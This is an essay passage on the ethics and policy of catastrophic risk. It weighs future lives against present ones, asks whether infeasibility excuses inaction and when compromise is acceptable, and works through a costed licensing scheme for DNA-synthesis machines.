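Baum and Wilson argue that a person's well-being matters equally whenever and wherever they live. In their thought experiment, someone chooses rules for society without knowing who she will be in it. She might be born in any century, so she has no reason to favour this one. They conclude that preventing a permanent collapse of civilisation should be humanity's first priority. They think people who value ecosystems or life in general should agree, because only humans are likely to carry life to other planets before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable.

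Giving future people equal weight can lead to disturbing conclusions. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate that 10^16 people could live in the future if humanity stayed on Earth. If each counts as much as a person alive today, a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction is worth ten billion lives, more than everyone now living. A policy that killed half the world's population to achieve that reduction would then seem justified. Baum and Wilson do not propose such a policy, but equal weight and simple multiplication do not rule it out.

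Giving future people equal weight also conflicts with democratic judgement. Most people in the survey by Schubert and his colleagues did not see extinction as uniquely bad unless prompted, so an assembly might give future people much less weight than Baum and Wilson would.

The disagreement matters less for many actual policies because, as Baum and Wilson point out, someone who gives less weight to distant generations still has strong reasons to prevent a catastrophe, particularly one that might come soon. Concern for future people is most persuasive as a reason to avoid permanent harm, and least so when used to justify inflicting great harm on people alive today.

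### Does infeasibility excuse anything?

A government has no duty to do what is impossible, but most obstacles to controlling dangerous technology only make action harder, and many exist because people are unwilling to act. The philosopher David Estlund imagines a man who dumps his rubbish by the road and pleads that he is too selfish to do anything else. Few people would accept this excuse. By the same reasoning, a president who blocks a treaty by refusing to sign it cannot use his unwillingness as an excuse.

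Other philosophers think people should take their own failings into account. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter describe Professor Procrastinate, the best person to review a new book. Ideally he would accept and write the review, but if he accepts, he will never write it. Jackson and Pargetter conclude that he should decline so that someone else can. A government that would ignore a strict treaty may do better to sign a modest one and keep it, especially if other countries would trust its promise to follow the strict treaty and relax their own precautions.

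Critics reply that this view lets people reduce their duties by behaving badly. The two views are easier to reconcile if blame is separated from advice. Other governments can blame a state for refusing strict inspections and still advise it to accept weak ones. On either view, a state still has a duty to expand what it will be able to do later.

A related question is whether to accept an arrangement that is unjust but attainable. People who might die while diplomats hold out for a fair treaty have a strong claim to an unfair one now. But an unfair treaty creates winners who will defend it, and the people who lose by it may have had no say in it. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, the non-nuclear states have waited more than fifty years for the disarmament they hoped for.

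In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit argues that it can be right to give up some justice for the sake of peace, but never to help establish or maintain a regime of cruelty and humiliation. By that standard, a treaty that charged poor countries too much for inspections might be tolerable for a while, but a world police force that could imprison people without trial would not be. The standard rules out only the worst compromises. For others, it matters a lot whether the losers can reopen the terms and whether the agreement makes a fairer one easier or harder to reach.

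### A licence for DNA-printing machines

Laws that make companies screen DNA orders do not cover laboratories that print their own. Baum and Wilson noted in 2013 that people could buy DNA synthesis machines online. Most benchtop machines print only short pieces, which a skilled user has to join together, but the machines are improving.

Suppose a country has 2,000 DNA synthesisers and requires a licence for each, which costs the owner $5,000 a year. Each machine checks requests against a list of dangerous sequences before printing anything. The fees total $10 million a year. If an engineered pandemic would cost $10 trillion, the scheme needs to reduce the yearly chance of such a pandemic by only one in a million to be worth its cost.

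But the licence could also slow the response to a natural pandemic. If one has a 2 per cent chance of occurring each year, and the paperwork would delay a vaccine by a day at a cost of $10 billion, the licence's expected cost rises by $200 million a year. To be worth its total cost, the licence must now cut the chance of an engineered pandemic by 21 in a million, so precaution alone is not enough to decide whether to require it. Exempting vaccine laboratories in an emergency would remove most of the extra cost, but would also help an attacker who worked in one.

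A citizens' assembly could decide whether to have a licence and who should pay for it. It could not easily approve the list of restricted sequences, because publishing the list would show attackers which ones matter. But if officials keep the list secret, outsiders cannot tell whether they have blocked harmless research. The legislature could publish the criteria for the list and let a few independent scientists inspect it. Experts would need the power to add a new virus within a day, with the assembly reviewing their decisions later.

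A $5,000 licensing fee is trivial for a rich university but could equal a technician's yearly pay in a poorer country. If manufacturers sold only to countries with a licensing office, scientists in countries without one could not buy a machine. A weaker check for poorer countries would solve that problem but attract anyone who wanted to avoid the stricter one. It would be better for the countries that make the machines to pay for licensing offices and fees in poorer countries, so that buyers everywhere face the same check.

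The police might want every machine to send a permanent record of what it prints to a central archive. That would help them trace an attacker, but nearly all the records would describe innocent research, and a thief could use them to steal companies' secrets. Keeping the records on the machine and requiring a warrant to read them would be less intrusive, though an attacker could destroy the machine. The power to read the records could expire after five years unless the legislature renewed it. The check on what the machines print should not expire so easily, because the machines would keep working without it.

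Giving future people equal weight would override all these compromises. If 10^16 future lives are possible, and the licence cut the risk of extinction by only one in ten billion, it would save a million lives in expectation. That could justify the archive, the delays and almost any fee, based on a number nobody can check. The harm a pandemic would do to people alive today is a sounder basis for setting the terms.

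Finally, universities and manufacturers might agree to support the law only if it exempted machines already in use. That would be unfair, because new laboratories would have to pay for a licence while established ones ran the same risk without paying. If the law could not pass otherwise, a legislator would have good reason to accept an exemption that ended after five years, when many of the old machines would need replacing anyway. She should resist a permanent exemption, because it would give owners a reason to keep their old machines running and to lobby against any later attempt to bring them under the law.
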